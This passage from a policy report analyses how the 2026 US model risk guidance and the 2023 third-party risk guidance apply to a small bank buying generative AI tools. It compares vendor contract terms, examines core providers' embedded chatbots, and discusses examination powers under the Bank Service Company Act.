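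The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They reasoned that smaller banks usually manage their models through internal practices suited to their size, and that leaving those banks out fits a tailored approach to supervision. The previous threshold, which only the FDIC used, was $1 billion. The new threshold is 75 times the example bank's $400 million in assets.

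The guidance may still be relevant to a smaller bank with significant exposure to model risk, either because its models are numerous and complex or because its business goes beyond traditional community banking. A $2 billion bank that lends nationwide through several online lenders, each with its own scoring model, could plausibly meet both conditions. The example bank, which has three AI subscriptions and a core system, meets neither condition.

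The OCC's bulletin is confusing about bank size. In a standard box for community banks, the OCC states that the guidance applies to all of them, "subject to the limitations discussed in the guidance", but those limitations exclude most of them from the intended audience. A banker who read only the box could easily conclude that the bank needed a model risk program.

### Vendor products and the promise of no criticism

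The agencies acknowledged that vendors may withhold code, data or methods that a bank would have for a model it built itself, but wrote that the principles still apply to vendor products. The bank, or an outside party it hires, should validate the product. That includes understanding the model's design, development data and performance, then monitoring whether it stays accurate and fit for its purpose. If the vendor has customised the model, the bank should document and justify the adjustments.

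In 2011 the agencies listed the evidence a bank should expect from its vendor. The new passage is mostly about what the bank should understand, which leaves open what happens if the vendor declines to explain. A large bank may be able to insist. The example bank could ask its core provider to describe a model's development data, but it has little leverage if the provider refuses, and changing core providers over one missing document would be disproportionate.

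The agencies wrote that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Their rules on the status of guidance already provided largely the same, but bankers can now find it in the guidance itself. A footnote preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner could not criticise a bank for having no list of its models, but could still act if the bank had lost a dangerous amount of money because nobody knew that a pricing model was in use.

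### The exclusion

In a footnote to the definition of a model, the agencies wrote that generative AI and agentic AI models "are novel and rapidly evolving" and are therefore "not within the scope of this guidance". They gave no other reason, and did not argue that such models are low-risk or that validation cannot work for them.

The agencies wrote in the footnote's next sentence that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for anything the guidance does not cover. The OCC repeated the exclusion twice in its covering bulletin but left that sentence out. A national bank that reads the bulletin but not the attachment will learn that generative AI is out of scope, but not how to choose controls for it.

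The example bank is thus outside the guidance because of both its size and its technology. Its staff assistant, loan-file summariser and customer chatbot all run on generative models, so they would stay out of scope even if the bank grew or met the exception for small banks that use many models. Under the 2011 definition, the summariser could count as a model because it calculates a debt-service ratio from figures that a language model extracted. The 2026 guidance excludes both the extraction, which is generative, and the division, which is simple arithmetic.

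For a bank with no model risk department, "risk management and governance practices" will mean its existing controls over lending, technology and suppliers. For instance, loan review would cover the summariser, since the staff who re-examine a sample of loans each year can check its summaries against the files during that review. Complaint handling would catch some of the chatbot's mistakes, but only those that customers notice.

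### A fraud score, and products that combine both kinds of model

The guidance still covers conventional statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic. For example, it covers a purchased card-fraud score, which is a quantitative estimate of how likely a payment is to be fraudulent. A complex statistical method produces the score from details such as the amount, the merchant and the time since the last purchase. The example bank is still too small to be in the main audience, but it can use the text as advice on what to check.

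The score is fairly easy to check, because customers report most of the fraud it misses. Suppose that in one month the score flags 60 of the bank's 20,000 card payments, and 10 payments turn out to be fraudulent, including 7 that were flagged. The score caught 70% of the fraud, and 53 of its 60 alerts, or 88%, were false alarms. Ten cases are too few to judge the score by, but after a year the bank would have a useful record to compare with the vendor's advertised figures. So the guidance covers a product that a small bank can check with a spreadsheet, but excludes the summariser, which is much harder to check.

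The agencies did not define "generative" or "agentic", and they gave no instructions for the many products that now contain both covered and excluded models. The sensible approach is to split such a product by function and look closely at the point where one part hands over to the other.

A fraud product might use a conventional model to compute the score and a language model to write a paragraph telling the analyst why the payment looks suspicious. The guidance covers the score but not the paragraph. The bank can test the score as above, then check on a sample of alerts whether the paragraph gives the factors that raised the score. A language model that sees only the payment details may write a convincing explanation unrelated to the calculation. An analyst who trusts that explanation could clear a fraudulent payment even though the score was right.

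The risk is greater when the generative part comes first. If a language model reads a borrower's tax return and passes an income figure to a conventional credit model, the credit model stays in scope. The agencies list input quality among the factors that determine a model's risk, so a proper validation of the credit model has to include the extracted income, even though the extraction tool is excluded. In a related example from Stanley, auditors trace data from a generative AI tool through a bank's credit models into its reserves for expected loan losses. If the summariser missed some lease payments, a loan officer might grade a $500,000 loan as sound when it was weak. A bank that reserves 1% against sound loans and 5% against weak ones would then set aside $5,000 instead of $25,000.

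Some products combine a score with an agent, such as an agent that freezes a customer's card when the score passes a threshold. The guidance covers the score but not the agent. The bank still has to consider the two together, because the threshold determines how many honest customers have their cards frozen.

Banks face a harder decision when a vendor replaces a conventional model with a generative one. If the vendor rebuilds its fraud score on a language model, the product still returns a number, and a wrong number does the same damage as before. On a plain reading, however, the guidance no longer covers the score, because the exclusion depends on the technology, not the use. A bank would be unwise to stop checking the score for that reason, and should probably check it more, since the new version has no track record.

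### Whether the exclusion leaves a gap

The main official defence came ten days after the guidance, in a speech by the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. Bowman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, argued that supervisors had stretched the 2011 guidance beyond its original purpose. On this view, new technologies may need a different approach, and it is better to remove generative AI from an unsuitable framework than to leave it there while the agencies decide what to do. Bowman also did not want guidance to keep smaller banks, which have fewer resources than their larger competitors, from new products.

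Stanley adds that banks can also lose by not using a model. Attackers can use AI to find weaknesses in a bank's software without validating it first, so a bank that must complete a validation designed for loan-loss models before deploying AI in its own defence may be less safe. This is a good argument for approving security tools quickly, but it gives little support for doing the same with a loan-file summariser, because reading loan files by hand does not make a bank more vulnerable to attack.

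An opinion article in American Banker agrees that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models created uncertainty and slowed careful adoption, and that the agencies were right to stop. But it objects that they removed one framework without supplying another. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors its generative AI and who challenges the results, and the bank will have to work out its own answers. The article predicts that AI agents will make this harder, because when one agent's output becomes another's input, a mistake can spread through a whole process before anyone sees it. The bank may also bear more of the cost of such mistakes than it realises, since standard policy wording has allowed insurers to exclude generative AI from general liability cover since January 2026.

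The GAO found SR 11-7 to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act, but the act defines a rule broadly, to decide which documents agencies must send to Congress, and a document can meet that definition without binding anyone. The same author therefore goes too far in inferring from the finding that SR 11-7 carried full supervisory expectations whatever the agencies called it. Bulletin 2025-26 does support the author's practical point, since the OCC admitted in it that banks had treated suggestions as requirements.

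Several politicians also want more from regulators. In a June 2026 letter about AI agents, Warner (2026), a US senator, asked the Treasury what it was doing to get banks, including community banks, "timely and actionable guidance" on overseeing AI, noting that much of the AI they use comes through vendors. In September, a group of state attorneys general wrote to Congress about the threat AI poses to the financial system. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that they want Congress to do the opposite of the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance.

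Stanley and Harker both deny that the exclusion leaves banks without rules. In Stanley's account, general expectations about risk management still apply, as do the laws on how banks use AI output. The agencies left generative AI out because it changes too quickly for a fixed framework, and banks would be wrong to read the footnote as a reprieve. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that regulators had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations, which fits this account.

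Banks still have duties, but the worry in American Banker was about how to meet them. A general duty to manage risk does not specify whether a loan officer should check every summary or one in twenty. Stanley also writes that validating these tools before deployment is "nearly impossible", which makes it harder to say what a careful bank should do instead. Examiners' questions are compatible with either view, because an examiner can ask about AI without having decided what a good answer is.

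The duties also matter less if examiners seldom enforce them. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat urged regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the bar for criticising banks, arguing that they could obstruct oversight of growing AI-enabled risks. The concern was mainly about serious threats such as cyberattacks. Even under the old policies, examiners would have given little attention to an error-prone AI assistant used by staff at a $400 million bank.

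Bowman's defence also has a weakness. Bowman expects "other risk-management and governance practices" to support the adoption of generative AI, and for a small bank that buys all its AI, the most relevant of these is third-party risk management. But in the same speech Bowman called the third-party guidance "vague in its scope and application" and said the Federal Reserve was working to update it. In April, therefore, the agencies moved small banks from model risk guidance that did not fit to third-party guidance that the agencies were about to rewrite.

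For the example bank, the direct loss is small, because SR 11-7 required little of a bank its size and never explained how to test a summary. The indirect loss could be larger. Big banks that had to validate a product used to press its vendor for evidence, and a small customer could then ask for the same evidence. If big banks stop asking for it on generative products, vendors will have less reason to prepare it. But big banks may keep asking, since they have their own reasons to want test results and many will probably keep using the 2011 methods.

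In November 2026, the OCC published a framework for its own examiners that covers some of what the April guidance excluded. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), reports that some model risk principles "may be instructive" for the systems it covers and that the framework sets no expectations for banks.

### The promised request for information

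When they issued the guidance, the agencies also said they planned to publish a request for information "in the near future". Agencies often use these formal invitations to comment before deciding what to propose. The OCC's bulletin said the request would cover model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative AI and AI agents. The OCC repeated the plan in a report that spring. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), a law firm's note on the report, describes this as a sign that formal guidance was coming.

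By early December 2026, more than seven months after the announcement, the agencies had apparently not issued the request for information, so banks had no questions to answer and no comment deadline. Goodwin's inference may turn out to be right, but a request for information does not commit the agencies to issuing guidance, which would normally require a draft and further work after the comments came in. The agencies last asked for information about model risk in 2021, alongside their statement on money-laundering models, and did not revise the model risk guidance until five years later.

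## The 2023 third-party guidance applied to a contract with a model vendor

A small bank that wants official advice on subscribing to an AI assistant must now rely mainly on the June 2023 interagency third-party guidance, until that is replaced. The Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC wrote it to cover suppliers of every kind, including payment processors, consultants and financial technology companies, and did not mention AI.

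### Scope, critical activities and the five stages

The guidance covers any business arrangement between a bank and another entity, with or without a contract or payment. Some commenters on the 2021 draft asked the agencies to exclude low-risk suppliers, or arrangements without a written contract. In the final notice, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies said they kept the broad scope because they expected these relationships to keep changing. They also removed a line that had excluded the bank's customers. Jonathan McKernan, an FDIC board member, objected that this made it unclear whether the guidance applied to depositors and borrowers, according to regreport.info's *Guidance for risk management in third-party relationships issued by agencies*.

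Because the guidance has a broad scope, the maker of a free chatbot is arguably a third party if the bank's marketing department uses the chatbot to write newsletters, even though the bank has not signed or paid for anything.

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies expect less oversight of low-risk suppliers and more of those that support "critical activities". An activity may be critical if the supplier's failure would expose the bank to significant risk, or if the activity significantly affects customers or the bank's finances or operations. Each bank decides which of its activities qualify, and the same activity can be critical at one bank and minor at another. The agencies also describe keeping a complete list of third parties and periodically reassessing the risk of each.

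The 2023 guidance divides a third-party relationship into five stages: planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, ongoing monitoring and termination. For each stage it lists factors that a bank "typically considers", including 14 for due diligence and 17 for contracts. These are examples, and the agencies told commenters not to treat them as a checklist. The board oversees the process, and the bank is supposed to document it and have it independently reviewed periodically.

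### The dissent and the 2024 guide

Some commenters wanted a safe harbour for small banks that lack the resources to vet suppliers thoroughly. The agencies did not provide one, but they simplified parts of the text and added more about flexibility.

Bowman (2023), in *Statement on Third Party Risk Management Guidance by Governor Michelle W. Bowman*, refused to support the guidance. Bowman wrote that the Federal Reserve's earlier guidance had come with tools to help small banks apply it, and that the new text had nothing similar. ICBA, a community bankers' trade group, backed the dissent the next day in *Statement on Interagency Guidance on Third Party Risk Management* (2023). Waller (2023), in *Statement on Third Party Risk Management Guidance by Governor Christopher J. Waller*, supported the guidance and pointed to the agencies' promise to develop resources for community banks quickly. In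 October, Bowman still argued in a speech on the Federal Reserve's website that "we should do better" for the smallest banks.

The promised resource arrived in May 2024, eleven months after the guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Third-Party Risk Management* (2024), which the three agencies wrote together, gives community banks questions to ask at each stage, places to look for answers, and a short worked example. Its suggestions include getting references from other banks that use the product and searching the internet for the vendor's name, which a bank with 60 employees can do in an afternoon. The agencies say the guide is neither a checklist nor a safe harbour, so it makes the work easier to start but does not reduce what supervisors might expect.

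None of the guide's worked examples involves AI. The closest it comes is a due diligence question about whether the third party uses "technologies that could introduce additional risk". For a model vendor the answer is always yes, and the agencies did not explain what a bank should do in that case.

### Planning for a staff assistant

Before the example bank makes purchase (a), the staff assistant, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies suggest that it work out:

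- why it wants the product, and what it will cost, including the cost of extra staff time and training;
- how the product will affect employees and customers;
- what confidential information the vendor will be able to see;
- whether the bank has the staff and expertise to oversee the vendor;
- how it would switch to another vendor or do the work itself.

A bank can get prices and a product description from the vendor's website and do the rest of its planning without the vendor's help. This makes planning the easiest stage for a small institution.

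The most important decision is whether employees may paste customer records into the assistant. If they may, the vendor has access to sensitive data, which is the first sign of a higher-risk activity listed in the Federal Reserve's 2024 guide, and the bank should do more at every later stage. If the bank forbids it and limits the assistant to work such as drafting letters and summarising regulations, a failure at the vendor would be a minor disruption, provided that employees follow the rule.

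The risk can also grow without anyone intending it. A loan officer who starts by asking the assistant about bank policy may be using it to write every credit memo a year later. This is a good reason to repeat the risk assessment and base the new one on how employees actually use the assistant.

### Due diligence on a model vendor

Much of the agencies' due diligence list concerns the vendor as a company, and a bank can check many of these points for a large model vendor about as well as for any other large supplier.

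- **Finances.** The agencies suggest reviewing audited accounts, securities filings, access to funds and pending lawsuits. A listed vendor has to publish much of this. A private one may offer a small customer nothing, which leaves the bank with news reports.
- **Security and staff.** Under Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum*, customers can request a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses a company's controls over matters such as security, and a summary of the latest penetration test, in which specialists try to break into its systems. Anthropic also describes its background checks, training and encryption. OpenAI provides its audit reports once a year on written request.
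- **Resilience.** The agencies suggest looking at recovery times and the results of continuity tests. Anthropic states that it tests its continuity plan every year, but does not promise customers the results.
- **Subcontractors.** StackPosture's *Anthropic subprocessors* (2026), an outside copy of the company's list, shows that in June 2026 Anthropic used Google, Amazon and Microsoft for cloud computing across all its products.
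- **Experience.** The bank can call other banks that use the assistant, as the 2024 guide suggests. It can also compare the vendor's marketing with what those banks have found.

The bank can use the subcontractor list to check whether it depends on a single provider for several activities, as the agencies suggest. Its core provider or email service may run on one of the same three clouds. Google also sells its own models, so if a bank kept Google's assistant as a backup for Anthropic's, an outage in Google's cloud might affect both.

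The agencies suggest learning about the vendor's insurance, its succession plans for key staff, and its contracts with other companies, but a bank that spends a few thousand dollars a month with the vendor is unlikely to get detailed answers. These gaps matter little for a drafting tool, so the bank can record them and proceed.

A SOC 2 report deserves some caution because it can be mistaken for a general certificate of quality. An auditor can find that only authorised employees have access to customer data without testing the model's answers. The agencies advise banks to consider whether the scope of such a report is relevant to the activity. For the assistant, the report is relevant to the security of the data employees enter but hardly relevant to the accuracy of the answers.

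### The contract

A small customer may accept a vendor's standard terms without negotiation. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* take effect when the customer accepts them online or first uses the service, whichever is earlier. An employee with authority to bind the bank could therefore enter the contract in a few minutes, before anyone has done due diligence. The bank should at least make sure that staff use a business account, because these terms, including their promises about data, do not cover Anthropic's consumer products.

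The table below compares the agencies' suggestions with Anthropic's terms as of November 2026 and with two OpenAI documents, the May 2025 version of the *Services Agreement* and the *Data Processing Addendum* (2025). The addendum took effect on January 1, 2026, and supplies the OpenAI entries on customer audits, incident notice and subcontractors. According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, a new version of the *Services Agreement* took effect the same day, so a bank should check the entries from the May 2025 version against the newer text.

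| Contract factor | What the agencies suggest | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of data | Bar the vendor from using bank and customer data except to provide the service or comply with the law | No training on customer content | No use of customer content to improve services unless the customer agrees |
| Retention after the contract ends | Timely return or destruction | Deletion within 30 days, except for legal duties, disputes or combating harmful use | Deletion within 30 days, except for legal duties or abusive content |
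| Right to audit | Periodic independent audits, and possibly the bank's own | Audit report on request; customer may audit data controls, usually once a year at its own expense | Audit report once a year; customer may audit only where data protection law requires it |
| Service levels | Clear performance measures | None; service comes "as is" | Service will match its documentation; no promise of accuracy |
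| Incident notice | Timely notice of security breaches | Within 48 hours of learning of a breach of personal data | "Without undue delay" |
| Subcontractors | Notice, and possibly a right of consent | Notice, then 15 days to object | Notice, then 30 days to object; either side may end the affected service if they cannot agree |
| Liability cap | In proportion to the bank's possible loss | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
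| Indemnity | Cover for claims caused by the vendor's misconduct | Intellectual property claims only | Intellectual property claims only |
| Changes to the service | Notice of significant operational changes | No clause on changes to the model; 30 days for most changes to the terms | Notice if an update materially reduces what the service can do |

The data clauses come closest to what the agencies suggest. By default, neither company trains its models on what a business customer types in. If employees paste in customer records, the vendors' standard data terms probably provide most of the safeguards that the binding information security standards require. With OpenAI, the bank still has to choose certain settings itself, including how long the company keeps data.

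The liability cap is much further from the agencies' suggestion. Suppose the bank pays $30 a month for each of its 60 employees, or $21,600 a year. An intruder steals customer records from the vendor, and the bank spends $120,000 on letters and credit monitoring, or $15 for each of 8,000 affected customers. The bank can normally recover no more than $21,600. Anthropic also excludes indirect losses, so the bank might recover less. OpenAI's 2025 agreement lifted that exclusion for breaches of its security commitments but kept the overall cap.

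The indemnities, in which one side agrees to cover claims against the other, are also lopsided. Both vendors will defend the bank, with some exceptions, if someone alleges that the service infringes a copyright or patent. A bank is more likely to face a complaint from a customer who received wrong information, and the vendors do not cover that. The bank must defend Anthropic against outside claims related to data the bank submits, except to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own breach or misconduct. The liability cap does not apply to this promise. OpenAI's 2025 agreement had a similar uncapped promise from the customer. The agencies specifically advise banks to look for clauses like these, which make the bank hold the vendor harmless.

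The agencies suggest that a bank should be able to leave a contract without penalty if a federal regulator orders it to. Anthropic offers no such clause, but its customers can leave at any time for any reason. However, Anthropic can also end the contract on 30 days' notice, or immediately if it reasonably believes that the law forbids it to provide the service, and it accepts no liability for losses when it suspends access. The difficulty this can cause became clear in June 2026, when the US government forced the company to withdraw two models. OpenAI's 2025 agreement bound both sides more closely for a fixed term, which made the supply more secure but leaving more difficult.

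The agencies also suggest a clause confirming that regulators may examine the vendor's work for the bank. Anthropic's standard terms do not include one. This gap is fairly small because the agencies' power to examine outsourced functions comes from statute, and the clause mainly makes the vendor aware of that power. But a drafting assistant probably does not perform a function on the bank's behalf in the sense the agencies had in mind.

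Escrow, which the agencies advise a bank to consider when it buys software, makes little sense for a model. In escrow, a neutral party holds the source code and releases it if, for example, the vendor becomes insolvent. The example bank could not realistically run a large model even if it received one.

### Ongoing monitoring

Once the bank is using a product, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies suggest reviewing reports on the vendor's performance and controls, meeting or visiting the vendor, and regularly testing the bank's own controls. The example bank can collect a new audit report each year, read notices about subcontractors and follow news about the vendor's finances. It will probably never get a meeting or a site visit.

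The bank also has to watch the contract for changes. Anthropic can change most of its terms by posting the new version online and waiting 30 days, so a bank that never checks the page may miss a change. A tracking service can help, although many of the alerts will be trivial. In May 2026, for example, ConductAtlas recorded that OpenAI had removed two words from the header of its business terms.

Incident notices cover less than a bank might expect. Under a rule that the agencies cite in the guidance, a bank must report a serious computer-security incident to its federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that one has occurred. Anthropic's 48-hour notice period does not make the bank break this rule, because the 36 hours start only when the bank makes that determination. But customers' data could be exposed for two days before the bank hears about it. Anthropic also defines a breach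 as a security failure that affects personal data, so this clause would not require notice of a fault that makes the model's answers worse, like the one in some Claude models in 2025.

Changes to the model are the weakest point. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI notified customers only if an update materially reduced the service's functionality, and customers then had five business days to decide whether to leave. An update can make a model better at most tasks but worse at reading tables in a tax return. The vendor could reasonably conclude that this did not reduce functionality and not notify the bank. Even with a notice, five business days is very little time for a small bank to find out whether the change affects its work.

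The agencies list many changes for a bank to monitor, including changes in the vendor's strategy, finances, insurance, key staff and subcontractors, but not changes in the product. The closest item is the vendor's performance "as measured against contractual obligations". Neither vendor commits to accuracy, so the bank has no contractual standard for measuring it.

### The quality of the output

The guidance applies best to AI vendors when it covers how they operate as companies: how they protect data, whether they can pay their bills and how they manage subcontractors. A bank can ask a model vendor much the same questions as it asks a payment processor, and large vendors have answers ready because other business customers ask too. The advice on contract negotiation applies less well because model vendors barely change their terms. The agencies never explain how to check whether a model's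 answers are right.

Under the 2023 guidance, due diligence includes assessing the vendor's ability to "perform the activity as expected", and the section on performance measures warns against rewarding speed "without regard for accuracy". A bank could read these passages as a reason to test the assistant before buying it. It could also treat employees' review of the assistant's drafts as one of its own controls, and check from time to time that the review is happening.

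These passages are written for vendors that perform a defined activity. A bank's contract with a payment processor, for example, can specify how many payments must arrive on time. With a staff assistant, the employee performs the activity and the vendor supplies a tool, so the bank and the vendor have not agreed on what counts as a correct result. The software firm in purchase (b) could promise that its summaries will include at least 98% of the liens in a set of test files, but the model vendor in purchase (a) has no defined task to make such a promise about.

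The vendors' contracts make the customer responsible for how it uses the model's output. Anthropic's customers must evaluate whether outputs are suitable for their use, including whether a person should review them. They must also tell their users not to rely on factual statements without checking them independently. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) state that output from ChatGPT for Financial Services may be inaccurate and that customers remain responsible for decisions they make with it. If a bank turns on features that let the assistant act for employees, the bank is also responsible for those actions and for supervising them.

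The vendor's terms give the bank clearer instructions about checking outputs than its supervisors' guidance does. A compliance officer could work through all 14 due diligence factors and all 17 contract factors, produce a thick, well-organised file, and still have no evidence that the assistant can answer a question about the bank's own overdraft policy. The bank would learn more about that from a few hours of testing with questions its staff can already answer than from the rest of the file.

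### When the bank cannot negotiate or get information

The agencies knew that small banks often have little bargaining power. If a vendor will not provide information, the agencies advise the bank to document what is missing, understand the risk, and then look for other sources of information, add its own controls or consider another vendor. If a vendor will not change its contract, the bank should decide whether the contract still meets its needs and whether it can accept the remaining risk. If not, it can look for another vendor or do the work in-house.

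In an example from the 2024 guide, a community bank wants to outsource its computing and finds the provider's standard audit rights inadequate. It asks for monthly test reports and the right to visit, and researches whether other providers would agree to such terms. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies end the example before the provider answers, and do not explain what the bank should do if the provider refuses and its competitors offer the same contract.

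A bank that moved from Anthropic to OpenAI on the terms in the table would gain two more weeks to object to a subcontractor and some protection against gross negligence. It would still have a liability cap of one year's fees, an indemnity limited to intellectual property and no promise of accuracy. A large cloud company might offer better terms on some points. But a few days of a lawyer's time could cost any vendor more than the $21,600 the example bank pays in a year, so vendors have good reason to refuse individual changes to a contract of that size.

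Banks raised this problem during the consultation. According to the Federal Reserve and the other agencies, commenters pointed out that in concentrated industries such as cloud computing, a bank may have no real alternative to a vendor that resists due diligence. Several asked the agencies to create a tool or support a group that would help small banks negotiate together. In response, the agencies acknowledged in the guidance that a bank may have limited negotiating power. They also noted that banks can sometimes do better by negotiating as a group, subject to antitrust law, but did not offer to organise such a group.

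Knowingly accepting the risk is workable for purchase (a), and is probably what most small banks should do. Although the bank cannot raise the liability cap, it can keep customer records out of the assistant, which removes most of the loss the cap would leave uncovered. Without a promise of accuracy from the vendor, the bank can require an employee to check anything that goes to a customer or into a loan file. These controls cost little and do not depend on the vendor. The bank would follow the agencies' advice closely if it kept a page in the file listing the terms it could not change and what it did about each.

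This works because the bank can easily do without the assistant. If the same contract covered something critical, such as software that determines which payments to release, the bank would have far fewer ways to protect itself, and documenting that it understood the risk would not reduce it. If no vendor offered better terms, declining the contract would be the sound choice.

If a bank declines the staff assistant, employees who are used to AI at home may use personal accounts for bank work. Those accounts fall under consumer terms that the bank has never reviewed, and they have no administrator to set the retention period. The bank therefore needs to enforce its ban, which may be harder for a small bank than supervising an account it pays for.

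Hundreds of small banks could follow this advice correctly and all accept the same terms from the same few vendors. Each bank's decision might be reasonable, but none would affect how a vendor runs its service, and a serious failure at one vendor would affect all of its bank customers at once. Under the 2023 guidance, each bank should watch for its own dependence on a single provider, but it cannot see or reduce the dependence of the banking system as a whole.

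## A model supplied inside a core provider's software

The example bank has no contract with the model vendor behind purchase (c), the customer chatbot in its core provider's software. It does have one for the staff assistant, even if it cannot change the terms. The core provider chooses the chatbot's model, agrees the terms and decides when to move to a new version, which it may do for all its customers at once. The bank can influence these decisions only through its contract with the core provider, which it may have signed years before the chatbot existed.

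### How the models reach small banks

A core provider can quickly put a model into many institutions. In its *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks' Engagement With Core Service Providers* (2025), the OCC cited a survey showing that the three largest providers served more than 70% of US depository institutions in 2022, and the largest served 42%.

Two of the largest core providers have announced products or plans of this kind. Fiserv said in December 2025 that it would build AI into its products with Microsoft Foundry, a service through which companies can use models from many vendors. FIS said in May 2026 that it was working with Anthropic to develop an AI agent for money-laundering investigations. FIS named its model vendor, but a bank that knows only that its chatbot runs on a platform like Microsoft's cannot tell whose model answers its customers. Even a bank that knows the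 vendor may still not know which of the vendor's several models the core provider picked, or what instructions the core provider added to it.

A bank may not learn much by asking a core provider's other customers. Community bankers told the OCC that some core providers use non-disclosure agreements that hinder the sharing of information about their prices, services and contract terms. A bank that has signed such an agreement may not be free to give another bank a reference.

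### Who can see what

Suppose a customer asks the chatbot, "Why did you charge me $35 yesterday?" In a typical design, each company involved in answering sees a different part of the exchange. The core provider's software looks up the account and the bank's fee schedule, adds standing instructions about tone and forbidden topics, and sends all of this to the model with the question. The model runs on a cloud company's computers and returns an answer, which the core provider may filter before the customer sees it.

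| Company | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The bank | Its own fees and policies, customer complaints, and any transcripts the core provider shares | The standing instructions, test results and terms agreed with the model vendor, and perhaps the model's name |
| Core provider | Questions, answers, account data, instructions and the version of the model it ordered | The model's training data, and the vendor's reasons for changing it |
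| Model vendor | The model's design and general test results, and the text of the chats if it runs the model itself | Whether an answer about this bank's fees was right |
| Cloud host | Which companies rent its computers, and how heavily they use them | What the chatbot is for, and how well it works |

If the core provider rents the model through a cloud company, the cloud company may run it without passing any text to the model vendor. This is better for customers' privacy, but it also prevents the vendor from noticing if its model misreads fee schedules.

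The bank knows the right answer about the $35, and the core provider has the record of what the chatbot told the customer. Measuring the chatbot's accuracy well requires both, so transcripts are probably the most useful thing the bank could ask for. The provider might charge extra for them. PYMNTS's *FinTechs and Community Banks Tell OCC to Open the Data Pipes* reports that First Seacoast Bank complained about costly custom reports and additional licence fees to get product-level data out of its systems.

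Supervisors also have trouble seeing down the supply chain. The OCC quoted a 2024 warning from the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US financial regulators, that regulators and firms can have "low visibility" into the use of common service providers. In May 2026, four trade groups for banks and financial technology companies said that banks may have limited leverage over AI developers and cloud companies, and may have limited visibility into them (Consumer Bankers Association, *Leading Banking and Fintech Groups Outline Proposed Third-Party Risk Management Reforms*, 2026). Generative AI and cloud companies had taken part in the discussion that led to the groups' proposals for reforming third-party risk management (Consumer Bankers Association, *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable*, 2026).

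### What the 2023 guidance expects about fourth parties

Under the 2023 third-party guidance, a bank deals with a fourth party mainly by looking at how the third party manages it. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies suggest assessing how the third party selects and oversees its subcontractors and makes sure they have effective controls. The agencies also suggest contract terms under which the third party reports on its subcontractors' performance and accepts liability for what they do.

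This division of labour is sensible because a bank with 60 employees could not usefully investigate a model vendor it has no dealings with, while a core provider has engineers, lawyers and enough business with the vendor to get answers. But the bank still has to find out whether the core provider investigated the vendor, and a reply that it "maintains a robust vendor management program" gives the bank little to assess.

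Banks have the most influence over a core provider when they sign or renew a contract, and bankers told the OCC that terms were getting longer. A bank that renewed for seven years in 2023 may have no right to be told about a model that the provider adds in 2026. If an administrator can switch on the chatbot with one click, there may be nothing to prompt due diligence on it.

The bank's risk rating for the core provider is unlikely to prompt a review of the chatbot. A core provider handles sensitive data, processes transactions and supplies essential technology, all signs of higher risk in the Federal Reserve's 2024 guide. The bank will already have put the provider in the top category, so the chatbot cannot raise the rating. The bank needs to assess the chatbot as a separate activity, with its own purpose and ways of failing.

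### The Bank Service Company Act

Federal banking agencies can examine a provider's work even where the bank cannot. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, when an outside company performs certain services for a bank, "such performance shall be subject to regulation and examination" by the agencies (quoted in Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers*, 2025). They can examine the work to the same extent as if the bank were doing it on its own premises.

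The services include posting deposits, calculating interest, preparing statements and notices, and other clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical or similar work for a bank. This list closely matches what a core provider does, so the act clearly covers the example bank's provider. It very likely covers the chatbot too, because telling a customer why a $35 fee appeared is clerical work that a bank employee would otherwise do, even when a language model does it.

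The agencies choose which providers to examine. *Risk-Based Supervision*, a page from an older edition of the federal examiners' technology handbook, describes joint examinations of selected companies, such as core processors and data storage companies. Examiners rate a provider from 1 (best) to 5 on its audit, its management, how it develops and acquires systems, and how it runs and supports them. Questions about how the provider chose and tested a model fit most naturally under development and acquisition. A good rating there would show that the provider has a sound process for such decisions, but not that the chatbot states the example bank's overdraft fee correctly.

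A bank can generally read the open part of a provider's examination report only after signing a contract with that provider, although the report would be more useful while the bank is still choosing. In its 2025 request, the OCC asked whether banks should get the reports, or selected information from them, during due diligence. It also asked whether the existing reports are frequent and transparent enough to help with monitoring. The latest report will not cover a chatbot that the provider added after the examination.

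### Whether the act reaches the model vendor

It is much less clear whether the agencies could use the act to examine the company that made the chatbot's model. The argument that they could starts with the act's wording, which covers any listed service that a bank "causes to be performed for itself, by contract or otherwise" and so does not require a direct contract. Congress wrote the power to cover the performance of the work, whoever does it. If subcontracting a task put it beyond examiners' reach, a core provider could escape examination by outsourcing its bookkeeping.

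On the other hand, a model vendor may not be performing a banking service. It supplies a general-purpose tool to the core provider, which turns the tool into a service for banks. An electricity company also supplies something the chatbot needs to run, and nobody thinks the act covers electricity companies. It is also odd to say that the example bank causes the vendor to do something when the bank does not know who the vendor is.

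The outcome probably depends on how much of the banking task the vendor carries out. A vendor that sells a bank access to the same model it sells to everyone is more like the electricity company, while one that builds and runs an agent to investigate the bank's suspicious transactions is more like a bookkeeper. Examining suppliers of general computing has some precedent, since Federal Reserve examiners inspected an Amazon data centre in Virginia in 2019. But banks have long stored their own records, and hardly any have trained a large language model.

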